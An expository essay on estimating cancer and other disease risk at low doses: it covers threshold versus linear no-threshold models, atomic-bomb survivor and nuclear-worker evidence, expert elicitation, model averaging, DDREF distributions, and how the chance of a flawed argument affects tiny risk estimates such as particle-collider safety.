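Here μ is the average of the logarithms (to base 10), σ is their standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose half the population has a threshold below 100 units and σ is 0.5. A dose of 10 units is two standard deviations below μ on the log scale and affects about 23,000 people in a million. A dose of 1 unit is four standard deviations below μ and affects about 32. A straight line from the first result down to zero would predict 2,300 at 1 unit. The formula never gives a risk of exactly zero at any dose above zero, but the risk falls so quickly that it can look like a threshold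 for the whole population.

The low-dose estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Crump and colleagues compare this lognormal curve with a gamma distribution, another standard curve for positive quantities. The two agree fairly closely through most of the observable range, but at a dose where the lognormal predicts that 10 people in a million are affected, the gamma predicts 10,000.

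Data on human differences don't settle which curve is right. Crump and colleagues fitted three distributions to 198 data sets on how people's bodies handle chemicals. The lognormal fitted best in only 38, although the differences in fit were mostly very small. The theoretical argument for the lognormal is that multiplying many independent influences on sensitivity tends to produce one. But the approximation is worst for the few people with extremely low thresholds, who determine the risk at low doses. In one of Crump and colleagues' calculations, which multiplies ten factors, the lognormal approximation gives a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true risk is 1 in 100,000.

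### Doses that add to an existing process

Most diseases also occur in people who were never exposed to the chemical or radiation under study. If an exposure speeds up a process that is already causing disease, even a very small dose may cause extra cases. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment* that when a carcinogen adds to an ongoing process, the response at low doses is linear under almost any model.

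Let H(x) be the risk of disease when the process has intensity x. Without the exposure the intensity is b, and a dose D raises it to b + D. The extra risk is

H(b + D) − H(b) ≈ H′(b) × D for small D,

where H′(b) is the slope of the curve at b. The curve may be flat near zero, or even have a threshold there, but that no longer matters if the background has already carried people to a point where it is rising. For instance, if H(x) = cx², the extra risk is c(2bD + D²). When D is a tenth of b, the linear term supplies 95% of it. When D is large enough to double the background risk, the linear term still supplies 83%. This fits the general finding of Crump, Hoel and colleagues for models in which cancer develops in several stages, that linear extrapolation is quite accurate as long as the extra risk is smaller than the spontaneous risk.

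A background process can also change the expected harm when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose that in the shifted model, with T between 5 and 25 mGy, the threshold applies to the dose and background together, and the background is equivalent to 15 mGy. There is a 50% chance that people are past the threshold before they receive any dose, so a tiny dose has half the expected harm it would have with no threshold. A dose of 5 mGy, which would be harmless without the background, causes an expected 313 cancers in a million people, or about 63% of the LNT figure.

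Background disease has a similar effect when thresholds vary between people. Hattis (1994) points out that illness or other causes may leave some people barely able to maintain a bodily function, so that a small further stress makes that function fail. If there are always some people this close to their limit, the number affected by a very small dose is proportional to the dose, even though every person has a threshold.

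Almost all the experts at the 2007 workshop found this kind of reasoning persuasive. White and colleagues report that these experts preferred linear extrapolation without a threshold for both cancer and other diseases, unless there was enough evidence for a different model. The experts pointed out that large studies of fine particles, ozone, lead, second-hand smoke and radiation show no obvious threshold, even where the biology is nonlinear. A small minority had reservations, because the body can repair or reverse some kinds of damage.

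*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by the US National Research Council, proposed three models for chemical risks. As Crump and colleagues describe them, two models assume that individuals have thresholds, with a linear population response in one and a nonlinear population response in the other. The third assumes a linear response in both individuals and the population. The report recommended choosing among the models based on the biology, instead of assuming that cancer has no threshold and other diseases do.

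### Objections to low-dose linearity

In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) reject linearity as a general rule for diseases other than cancer. They think the Research Council's scheme would nearly always lead assessors to a linear population response, because assessors would have to rule out every mechanism that could produce one. Their main objection is that adding to the background requires special conditions. The exposure must act on the same process that causes the existing cases, and some people must be on the verge of illness. Small doses must also shift the process by some amount, which is doubtful if the body resists such changes. If the body fully compensates for a small dose, the intensity stays at b and the slope H′(b) is irrelevant. Rhomberg and colleagues therefore call the argument circular,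 since its conclusion that the disease has no threshold rests on the assumption that one step has none.

That is too strong if there is independent evidence about the step in question. For example, a chemist might find that a substance damages DNA in proportion to dose, and the background argument would then explain why cancer should rise in proportion too. Rhomberg and colleagues themselves consider additivity plausible for carcinogens that damage DNA, because a mutation either happens or doesn't, and a single altered cell can multiply into a tumour. Their objection is therefore weaker for radiation than for a chemical that gradually impairs an organ, where illness requires many cells to fail together.

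Some of Rhomberg and colleagues' examples are weaker evidence against low-dose linearity than they seem. They say that linearity would amount to assuming that a millionth of a gram of aspirin could cause internal bleeding in at least some people. Everyday experience could hardly refute that assumption, even though it sounds absurd. If a gram caused bleeding in 1 person in 1,000, a linear model would predict that a millionth of a gram would cause it in 1 person in a billion, which nobody would notice.

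Rhomberg and colleagues also dispute that differences between people produce a straight line. They argue that such differences broaden the curve, which should be lognormal because influences on sensitivity multiply. They are right that variation alone doesn't guarantee linearity, as the example with 23,000 and 32 cases shows. But the case for a lognormal is no stronger at low doses, because a lognormal can be badly wrong about the people with the lowest thresholds. The response near zero depends on how many people have thresholds near zero, which neither argument establishes.

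Errors in measuring exposure are a more serious problem for the evidence from large studies. Someone whose recorded exposure is just below a threshold may really have been above it, or the reverse. Averaging over these errors blurs the curve much as averaging over different thresholds does. Rhomberg and colleagues cite simulations of air pollution in which everyone had the same strict threshold, but the relationship looked linear when the errors were as large as those in real studies. In other simulations, statistical methods correctly selected a threshold model in 52% to 90% of cases, depending on the size of the error and where the threshold was. A linear result from such a study is therefore only moderate evidence against a shared threshold.

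The two sides agree on what low-dose linearity means. *Science and Decisions* uses the term for a straight line close to zero dose, and Rhomberg and colleagues accept its warning that the line need not continue up to the doses at which scientists have observed harm. The slope near zero could be far gentler than a line drawn down from those doses would suggest. Someone who accepts the background argument still has to estimate that slope, and animal experiments help little because the slope depends on how many people are already close to becoming ill.

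## How the probability of a threshold is set

The probability p that radiation-induced cancer has a threshold is a degree of belief, because the threshold either exists or doesn't and so p can't be measured as a frequency. Assessors can base p on statistical fits to exposed populations, the biology of DNA damage, interviews with experts or a formal average over competing models, and these methods can give very different values.

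Some opponents of LNT object to using such a probability at all. According to Wojcik and Zölzer, Waltar and colleagues accept only probabilities that come from observed frequencies in exposed people and dismiss estimates of low-dose risk as personal belief. But an assessor who responds by setting the low-dose risk to zero is also acting on a belief, because that treats the threshold as certain (p = 1).

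### Fitting a threshold to the data

In *Radiation-Related Cancer Risks at Low Doses among Atomic Bomb Survivors*, Pierce and Preston (2000) looked mainly at about 50,000 survivors who had been within 3 km of the explosions and received less than 500 mSv. About 7,000 of them developed solid cancers (tumours, as opposed to leukaemias) between 1958 and 1994. Pierce and Preston fitted the shifted threshold model with different values of T. The best fit was T = 0, which is LNT, and the 95% upper limit on T was 60 mSv.

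The survivors provide strong evidence against a threshold of 100 mSv but almost none about a threshold of 10 mSv, so that limit rules out less than it seems to. On the usual approximation, the logarithm of the probability of the observed cancers falls with the square of the threshold T. The observed cancers are then 96% as probable with a threshold at 10 mSv as with none, 86% as probable at 20 mSv, about 25% at 60 mSv and 2% at 100 mSv.

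The low-dose data are limited even in such a large study. Of the 30,524 survivors who received between 5 and 100 mSv, 4,119 developed a solid cancer, and the linear model attributes only 77 of those cancers to radiation. Chance alone would typically change the total by about 64 in either direction. Pierce and Preston still found an excess below 100 mSv, but it was only just statistically significant (one-sided P = 0.05).

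The upper limit also depends on factors that have little to do with thresholds. It rises to 100 mSv if the analysis includes people who were more than 3 km away, whose cancer rates were about 5% higher than the nearer survivors' estimated rate at zero dose. It rises by about the same amount if the Hiroshima bomb released more neutrons than the dose estimates assumed. Thresholds above 60 mSv fit poorly more because of an unexplained excess of cancers at 150–300 mSv than because of the data near 60 mSv.

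Hoel and Li argued that a threshold or a curve fitted an earlier version of the survivor data better than a straight line did. For each of eight cancer types, they found slightly fewer cases at 10–100 mSv than a straight line predicted. Pierce and Preston repeated the comparison with longer follow-up and a different statistical method, and found slightly more cases than predicted for five of the eight. Most of the differences were tiny in both analyses, so neither count should change p much.

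Some individual cancers look different from the total for all solid cancers. *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes* (Hamada and Fujimichi, 2014), a review, cites an analysis of bone sarcoma among the survivors that estimated a threshold of 0.85 Gy, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.85 Gy. The interval excludes zero, so a threshold fits better than LNT for this cancer. This doesn't contradict Pierce and Preston's result, because bone sarcoma is too rare to have much influence on the total. An assessor could reasonably use a high p for bone sarcoma and a low one for everything else. However, when many cancers are searched for thresholds, a few will appear to have one by chance.

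Estimates of the threshold for cataracts have fallen over time, which is a reason for caution about any threshold that rests on a statistical fit. Hamada and Fujimichi report that the ICRP put the threshold at 15 Sv in 1977, above 8 Gy in 1984 and at 0.5 Gy in 2011. By then, studies of the bomb survivors suggested that there might be no threshold. Longer follow-up tends to lower these estimates because slow-developing damage has time to appear. The ICRP also defines this kind of threshold as the dose that affects 1% of exposed people, so some harm is expected even at 0.5 Gy.

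Nuclear workers provide a different test because they receive their doses slowly. The International Nuclear Workers' Study (INWORKS) combines records from France, Britain and the United States. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* describes an earlier round, which linked the personal dosimeter readings of 308,297 workers to death registers. Each gray raised the death rate from solid cancers by an estimated 47% (90% interval 18% to 79%). The more recent estimate in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* is 52% (interval 27% to 77%). Leaving out lung cancer lowers the newer estimate only to 46%, so differences in smoking probably don't explain most of the effect.

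Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, followed 167,003 workers on the British register for an average of 32 years. They found that deaths from all cancers except leukaemia increased by 28% per sievert (90% interval 6% to 53%). Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so an assessor shouldn't treat the two results as independent.

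The positive slope in the worker studies is much better evidence against a repair threshold than against a threshold in total lifetime dose. If the threshold were a total of 10 mGy, workers with much larger totals would still have extra cancers, and the fitted slope would hardly change. But many people expect a threshold because they think that cells fully repair a small dose before the next one arrives. Pierce and Preston give the annual limit for workers as 20 mSv, which is about 0.08 mSv per working day. If cells completely repaired doses of that size, there should be almost no slope, except from the larger doses that some workers received under older, looser limits.

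### Damage, repair and the case against LNT

Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016), in *Epidemiology Without Biology*, argue that supporters of LNT consider the damage radiation does but ignore the body's response to it. They calculate that normal metabolism alters DNA about 2.5 million times as often as background radiation does at the average American dose of 3 mSv a year. On their argument, a body that copes with that much damage should easily cope with slightly more.

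This comparison treats all DNA damage as equally dangerous. Wojcik and Zölzer reply with the findings of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which reviews the evidence that the ICRP relies on. A single track of radiation through a cell can damage DNA in several places very close together. Cells often repair such clusters wrongly, but they are well equipped to repair the scattered damage from metabolism. The ratio of 2.5 million is therefore weak evidence about the ratio of dangerous mutations.

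Single tracks also explain why scientists expect a straight line at low doses. Lowering the dose D reduces the number of tracks but not the damage each one does. If a track has a probability f of leaving a mutation that leads to cancer, the number of cancers is proportional to f × D, however small f is. Better repair lowers f and makes the line less steep, but only perfect repair produces a threshold. Much of the evidence that cells repair radiation damage therefore supports a larger DDREF, and it supports a higher p only if the repair might be complete.

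Sacks and colleagues have another argument that avoids this problem. They accept that the initial damage may be proportional to dose, but say that small doses stimulate the body's defences. Cells make more repair enzymes and antioxidants, badly damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system removes others. These defences act on damage from every source, so a small dose of radiation could prevent more cancers from metabolic damage than it causes. The net effect could then be zero or beneficial, even though no repair is perfect.

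If this happened reliably, it would justify a high p. Wojcik and Zölzer report that UNSCEAR reviewed these adaptive responses in 1994 and found no evidence that their benefits outweighed the harm from the radiation. They describe the results of adaptive-response experiments as variable, and Wojcik has worked on such experiments. In 2021, UNSCEAR concluded that the known mechanisms imply no threshold down to at least 10 mGy. That leaves more room for doubt at 1 mGy, so someone could consistently set a low p at 20 mGy and a considerably higher one at 1 mGy.

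Sacks and colleagues also point out that natural background radiation reaches 260 mSv a year in some places, and claim that nobody has documented any ill effects from it. But they say that the small excess harm from a low dose would probably be undetectable even if LNT were true. If so, the absence of documented effects at low doses is only weak evidence against LNT.

### Asking experts for a probability

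No biological formula gives p, so someone has to choose a value. The US EPA has tried to do this systematically for fine particles in the air (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Industrial Economics, a consultancy, interviewed 12 experts for about eight hours each for its *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006). Other researchers had nominated the experts, most of whom were epidemiologists. The interviewers asked how much the annual death rate among American adults would fall if the average concentration of particles fell by 1 microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³).

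Experts who believed in a threshold could include one and give probabilities for where it lay. All 12 thought individuals probably have thresholds, but 11 rejected a threshold for the whole population. Seven of them reasoned that people differ so much in susceptibility that some would probably be vulnerable at any concentration. None of the experts could name a study with strong evidence for a population threshold, although two cited research showing how hard it is for such studies to detect one.

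The exception, whom the report calls Expert K, gave a 50% probability that a threshold existed. If it did, he thought there was an 80% chance that it was no higher than 5 µg/m³ and a 20% chance that it was between 5 and 10 µg/m³. Industrial Economics combined these into a single distribution for T, with 50% of the probability at zero, 40% between 0 and 5, and 10% between 5 and 10 µg/m³.

If the probability in this distribution is spread evenly within each range, p is 0.30 at 2.5 µg/m³, 0.10 at 5 µg/m³, 0.06 at 7 µg/m³ and zero from 10 µg/m³ upwards. So an expert who is evenly divided on whether a threshold exists can still be 94% confident that 7 µg/m³ is not below one. This is easy to miss when people ask an expert only whether there is a threshold.

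In the mortality curve, the threshold was a level below which further reductions save no lives, as in the shifted model. Expert K's central estimate, for concentrations up to 16 µg/m³, was that deaths fall by 0.4% for each µg/m³ removed. At around 7 µg/m³, his uncertainty about the threshold lowers the expected reduction only to about 0.38%. He separately judged it only 35% likely that the particles caused any of the deaths, and including this lowers the figure to about 0.13%. If the particles cause no deaths, the effect is zero at every dose, and here that possibility lowers the estimate far more than the threshold does.

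Expert L's answers also allow for a threshold, although Industrial Economics recorded him as having specified none. He was 99% confident that particles cause deaths at concentrations above 10 µg/m³ but only 75% confident that they do at lower ones. These answers imply a probability of about 24% that particles are deadly only above 10 µg/m³. At 7 µg/m³, this is four times Expert K's threshold probability. If every expert has equal weight, the panel's average p at that concentration is about 0.025, and most of it comes from Expert L.

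The 12 experts relied mainly on the same two long-term studies of American adults, so their opinions are not 12 separate pieces of evidence. An error in those studies could have misled nearly all of them in the same direction. Thresholds had been more common in an earlier pilot with five experts. Industrial Economics attributes the differences between the two panels mostly to new research, though the choice of experts may also have contributed.

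### Averaging over models

Model averaging is a more mechanical way to get p. The assessor gives each model a prior weight, calculates how probable the observed data would be if that model were true, and multiplies the two. The assessor then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the final weights add up to 1.

A threshold model makes different predictions for different values of T, so the assessor has to average over them. Write p₀ for the prior probability that a threshold exists, π(T) for the prior distribution of its position, and L(T) for the probability of the data with a threshold at T, relative to their probability with no threshold. The new probability that a threshold exists is

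p₀A/(p₀A + 1 − p₀), where A = ∫ L(T)π(T) dT.

A is the average of L over all the thresholds the assessor considered possible before seeing the data. If π includes many thresholds that fit badly, A is small and the threshold model loses weight, even if other thresholds fit well.

The survivors' data show how much this matters. The table uses the same approximation as before, in which L is 0.96 at 10 mSv and about 0.25 at 60 mSv. All three assessors start with a 50% probability that a threshold exists. They differ only in how high they think the threshold could be, and each treats every value up to that maximum as equally likely.

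| Highest threshold considered | Probability that a threshold exists, after the data | p at 10 mSv before the data | p at 10 mSv after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 200 mSv | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 mSv | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The same data leave one assessor undecided about whether there is a threshold and the third assessor almost certain that there isn't. The third assessor is confident because they took thresholds of several hundred millisieverts seriously, and the data then refuted those thresholds. This gives little reason to reject a threshold at 10 mSv, which fits the data nearly as well as LNT. It would be more sensible to base π on the biology and report how the answer changes with other choices.

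Some statisticians use the Akaike information criterion (AIC) instead of specifying π. The AIC scores a model by its best fit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) includes an example from Daniels and colleagues, who studied deaths and particles of up to 10 micrometres in 20 American cities. For deaths from all causes, a model without a threshold had a better AIC than a threshold model or a flexible curve. Deaths from causes other than heart and lung disease had an apparent threshold at about 50 µg/m³. A review committee warned that errors in measuring exposure could hide a threshold and that the AIC was not designed to judge theories about what causes disease.

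The criterion can also be used to weight the models. A model whose score is worse than the best by d gets e^(−d/2) times the best model's weight. These weights can be misleading when there is no sign of a threshold. In Pierce and Preston's analysis the best threshold was zero, so the threshold model fits exactly as well as LNT but has one more number to adjust. This makes its score worse by 2, which gives it 27% of the total weight. Because its threshold is at zero, the model predicts harm at every dose, so the 27% is not an estimate of p.

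### What a null result is worth

Studies of low doses often find no statistically significant harm. Such a result is more probable if the dose is harmless, so it should raise p, but the size of the change depends on the study's power, which is the chance that it would have detected the harm predicted by LNT. Suppose the study has a 5% false-positive rate. After a null result, the threshold probability is

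0.95p/(0.95p + (1 − power)(1 − p)).

An assessor starts at p = 0.5 and reads about a null result from a study with 20% power. A null result has a probability of 95% if the dose is harmless and 80% if it is harmful, so p rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54. If the study had 80% power, a harmful dose would produce a null result only 20% of the time, and p would rise to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.83.

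| Power of the study | p after a null result | p after a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Many disputes about low doses involve studies like the one in the first row. Columbia University's *Radiation and Cancer*, a set of lecture slides, mentions a study of 120,000 nuclear workers with doses of about 40 mSv. The results were consistent both with no risk and with the risk estimated from the bomb survivors. Pierce and Preston, writing about the survivors, consider it neither statistically sound nor prudent to assume zero risk in a dose range just because the excess there isn't significant.

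About nine independent null results from studies with 20% power raise p as much as one null result from a study with 80% power. But a significant result from one of the weaker studies cancels about eight of those null results, so a reader has to know about all the studies. If journals are more likely to publish significant findings, an estimate of p based only on published papers will be too low.

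The 5% false-positive rate also accounts only for chance. Suppose the more exposed people in a study smoke slightly more, which raises the false-positive rate to 15%. The same bias makes real harm easier to detect, so power rises from 20% to about 41%. A significant result then lowers p from 0.5 to 0.27, instead of to 0.20.

A null result at one dose also raises p at lower doses, because in all the threshold models any dose below a harmless one is also harmless. Evidence of harm lowers p less at smaller doses than at the dose studied, so a very convincing study that finds harm at 15 mGy could reduce p to almost zero at that dose and leave it fairly high at 1 mGy.

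### Counting the evidence once

The increase from 0.5 to 0.83 assumes that the assessor knows how harmful the dose is if there is no threshold. If the DDREF is uncertain, a null result could also mean that the dose does some harm, but less than expected. An assessor who uses the null result to raise p and then uses it again to raise the DDREF will underestimate the risk.

Suppose that p is again 0.5, and that if there is no threshold, the DDREF is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The expected harm is then 37.5% of what it would be with no threshold and a DDREF of 1. A study has 80% power to detect the full harm, but only about 34% power to detect half of it. It finds nothing significant. The probability of that result was 95% with a threshold, 66% with a DDREF of 2 and 20% with a DDREF of 1. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives

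- threshold: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- no threshold, DDREF of 2: 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.164
- no threshold, DDREF of 1: 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050

After dividing by the total, p is 0.69 and the expected harm is about 19% of the full amount. If the assessor had raised p to 0.83 on the assumption that the DDREF was 1, and then updated the DDREF separately, the expected harm would have been about 11%. This mistake would have lowered the estimated risk by over 40% without any additional evidence.

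Assessors can make this mistake in practice because the same studies bear on both numbers. *Radiation dose rate effects* compares the cancer risk per gray in people exposed slowly with the risk in comparable bomb survivors. For workers at the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, each gray raised the death rate from most solid cancers by 16%, compared with 46% among the survivors. An assessor could take this as support for a DDREF of about 3, or as a sign that many of the workers' small doses were harmless, but shouldn't apply both corrections in full. Results for other groups support neither correction. The increase per gray was 29% in one INWORKS analysis, compared with 28% in the survivors, and 60% in people who lived along the contaminated Techa River, compared with 50% in the survivors.

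The experts in the EPA study had read the main research on particles before they gave their probabilities, so their values of p already reflected it. Updating Expert K's distribution with one of those studies would count that study twice. Only research that appeared after the interviews, or that the experts had not known about, should change their probabilities.

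## Models that predict more harm, and errors in the whole argument

Allowing for a possible threshold can only lower the estimated risk. Unless models that predict more harm than LNT are certainly false, an assessor who gives weight only to LNT and models that predict less harm will underestimate the risk. Richard Wakeford notes in his guest editorial to the published ICRP report that some critics of LNT think small doses are harmless or even beneficial, while others think they do more harm than the straight line predicts.

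In some experiments, damage appears in cells that no radiation track has crossed (the bystander effect). In others, new damage keeps appearing in the descendants of irradiated cells (genomic instability). Either effect could make a small dose more harmful than LNT predicts, while adaptive responses could make it less harmful. Wakeford thinks we can't yet tell from laboratory evidence how much any of this matters for human cancer.

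### Putting weight on steeper models

Suppose each model predicts some multiple m of the LNT harm and has a probability w. Then

expected harm = aD × (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …).

The factor of 1 − p for a possible threshold is the special case in which m is either 0 or 1. An assessor who gives 30% to no harm, 50% to LNT and 20% to twice the LNT harm gets

0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9,

so 90% of the LNT estimate remains. With the same 30% on no harm and the other 70% on LNT, only 70% would remain.

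Even an unlikely steep model can raise the expected harm considerably, because harm can't fall below zero but can be many times the LNT figure. Moving one percentage point of probability from LNT to no harm lowers the expected harm by 1% of the LNT figure, while moving it to a model with five times the harm raises it by 4%. A 10% chance of four times the LNT harm cancels a 30% chance of no harm.

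The upper limit can rise even when the mean falls. For American men, the 30/50/20 weights reduce the mean from 0.17 to about 0.15 per gray but raise the upper limit from 0.36 to about 0.46.

The steeper model also changes how an assessor should update on a new study. If the only candidates are no harm and LNT, no result can raise the expected harm above the LNT figure. With the 30/50/20 weights, the expected harm starts at 90% of the LNT figure. If a study has a 20% chance of detecting the LNT harm, and therefore about a 48% chance of detecting twice as much, a null result lowers the expected harm to 77% of the LNT figure and a significant result raises it to 139%.

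### Four distributions for the DDREF

In radiation protection, models that predict more harm at low doses are usually represented by DDREF values below 1. Land and colleagues compare four probability distributions for the DDREF. Those from the EPA and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an American advisory body, ran from 1 to 5, which excludes any extra harm per gray at low doses. Grogan and colleagues, who advised Colorado's health department, included values down to 0.2, which would make small doses five times as harmful per gray as large ones. The fourth distribution, which underlies the estimate of 0.17, ran from 0.5 to 5 and comes from a 2003 report by two federal agencies, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

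| DDREF distribution | Lowest DDREF | Mean risk per gray | Upper limit per gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DDREF | – | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| EPA | 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| NCRP | 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Grogan and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| NCI/CDC | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

According to Land and colleagues, the Grogan distribution differs from the NCRP's mainly in giving a small probability to extra harm at very low doses. This hardly changes the mean but raises the upper limit by about a fifth. But the size of that increase is doubtful, because a chart in the same draft gives the NCRP's upper limit as 0.27, which would make the two limits almost equal.

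The NCI/CDC estimate is the highest of the four, mostly because its distribution divides the probability differently among DDREF values of 1 and above. It also gives a probability of 1% to a DDREF of 0.5 and 4% to 0.7, but these two values together supply about 11% of the mean. Moving their probability to a DDREF of 1 would lower the mean only from 0.17 to 0.16. Adding values below 1 therefore does little to balance the discount for a threshold if the assessor gives them hardly any weight.

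More recent work assigns a higher probability to extra harm. In *Probability Distribution of Dose and Dose-Rate Effectiveness Factor*, Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues (2018) estimate a median DDREF of 1.3, with a 90% interval from 0.47 to 3.6. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, there is about a one-in-three chance that the DDREF is below 1. Dividing the risk by the median DDREF would lower it by 23%, but the mean risk falls by only about 10% because low DDREF values raise the average.

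*ProZES* describes German software that estimates the probability that radiation caused a person's cancer. The software uses a similar factor for dose rate, with a lognormal distribution centred on 1, so half the risk and twice the risk are equally likely. This raises the expected harm, because the average of a half and two is 1.25. The distribution widens as the dose rate falls, which raises the average further.

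### When the argument itself is wrong

All of these averages cover only the models that someone has thought to include. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the whole argument behind an estimate is wrong because of a mistake nobody has noticed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

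A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

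A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues use this rate to suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand for each simple calculation in a risk assessment. The mistaken 1/p in Land and colleagues' report is such an error.

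An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because the model built from that theory leaves something out, or because the calculation is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 used a model that left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's materials. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

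Writing T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, Ord and colleagues break the probability of a sound argument into

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If each of the three factors is 99.9%, the chance of a flaw is about 0.3%. The usual distinction between uncertain parameters and uncertain models would miss part of this chance, because it doesn't cover calculation mistakes or a theory that everyone wrongly accepts.

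### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State was that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis started from how often cosmic rays collide in open space. Any lumps of strange matter from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars. Combined with estimates of how often stars explode, this put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, more than a million times the reported risk.

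The cosmic-ray argument had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The worry about the larger machine at CERN, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), was mainly about black holes. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues grant that the safety analysis had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Even then, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to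 assume this without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the last word.

That conclusion depends heavily on P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found a real flaw, yet their corrected limit was lower than the 1999 one, partly because they drew on a different analysis of the collider. A chance of disaster below 0.15% may therefore be easier to defend than Ord and colleagues suggest, although someone still has to argue for it.

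The formula undermines extremely small estimates more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC's black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the analysis has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong and, if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a billion. The total probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹³, which is 10²⁷ times Mangano's figure. That implies only 0.00065 expected deaths, so someone can reject the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure and still think the collider is safe enough to run.

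Independent arguments reduce the risk of error most effectively. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC analysis had three arguments for safety. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should keep an electric charge that would make black holes produced by cosmic rays stop inside planets and stars. Third, if they are both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars limits how fast they could grow. These arguments share some physics, so their errors are not fully independent, and multiplying their chances of being flawed would underestimate the chance that all three are flawed.

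### Why zero is a fragile estimate

A model that predicts no harm adds nothing to the average, so all the expected harm comes from the other models. LNT predicts 77 extra cancers if a million American men each receive 1 mGy. Someone who is 99% sure that the dose is harmless, and otherwise believes LNT, should expect 0.77 extra cancers. If their confidence falls to 98%, the expected number doubles. Someone who is 99% sure of LNT, and otherwise believes the dose is harmless, should expect about 76, and a fall to 98% lowers that by only about 1%.

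Few people can tell whether they are 98% or 99% sure of something. The difference hardly matters when the rival model predicts 77 cancers in a million people. But if it predicts a billion deaths, 99% confidence in the model that predicts no harm still leaves 10 million expected deaths, and each additional percentage point of doubt adds another 10 million.

When an argument gives a probability close to zero, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers the estimate if the argument concludes that disaster is nearly certain. For a risk in the middle of the range, doubt might move the estimate in either direction.

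Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. If their own estimate of one in a million gets the remaining 10%, the weighted average is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Does this let in every imagined harm?

If an assessor always gives a rival model 1% weight, anyone can make an activity look intolerable by imagining a large enough disaster. Making the claimed harm ten times as large makes the rival's contribution to expected harm ten times as large, without any new evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this objection "Pascal's mugging" and answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but the objection still applies to cases where the probability is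 tiny.

Evidence can limit how much harm the rival model can predict. Land and colleagues list average natural doses of 0.38 mSv a year from cosmic rays and 0.46 mSv from rocks and soil, or about 25 mSv over 30 years. In the imagined population where 10% of people develop cancer over 30 years, under LNT at 0.1 per gray, this radiation accounts for a quarter of a percentage point. The radiation can't cause more cancers than there are, so at these doses it can't be more than about 40 times as harmful as LNT predicts. A claim that it is 1,000 times as harmful at these doses therefore deserves no weight.

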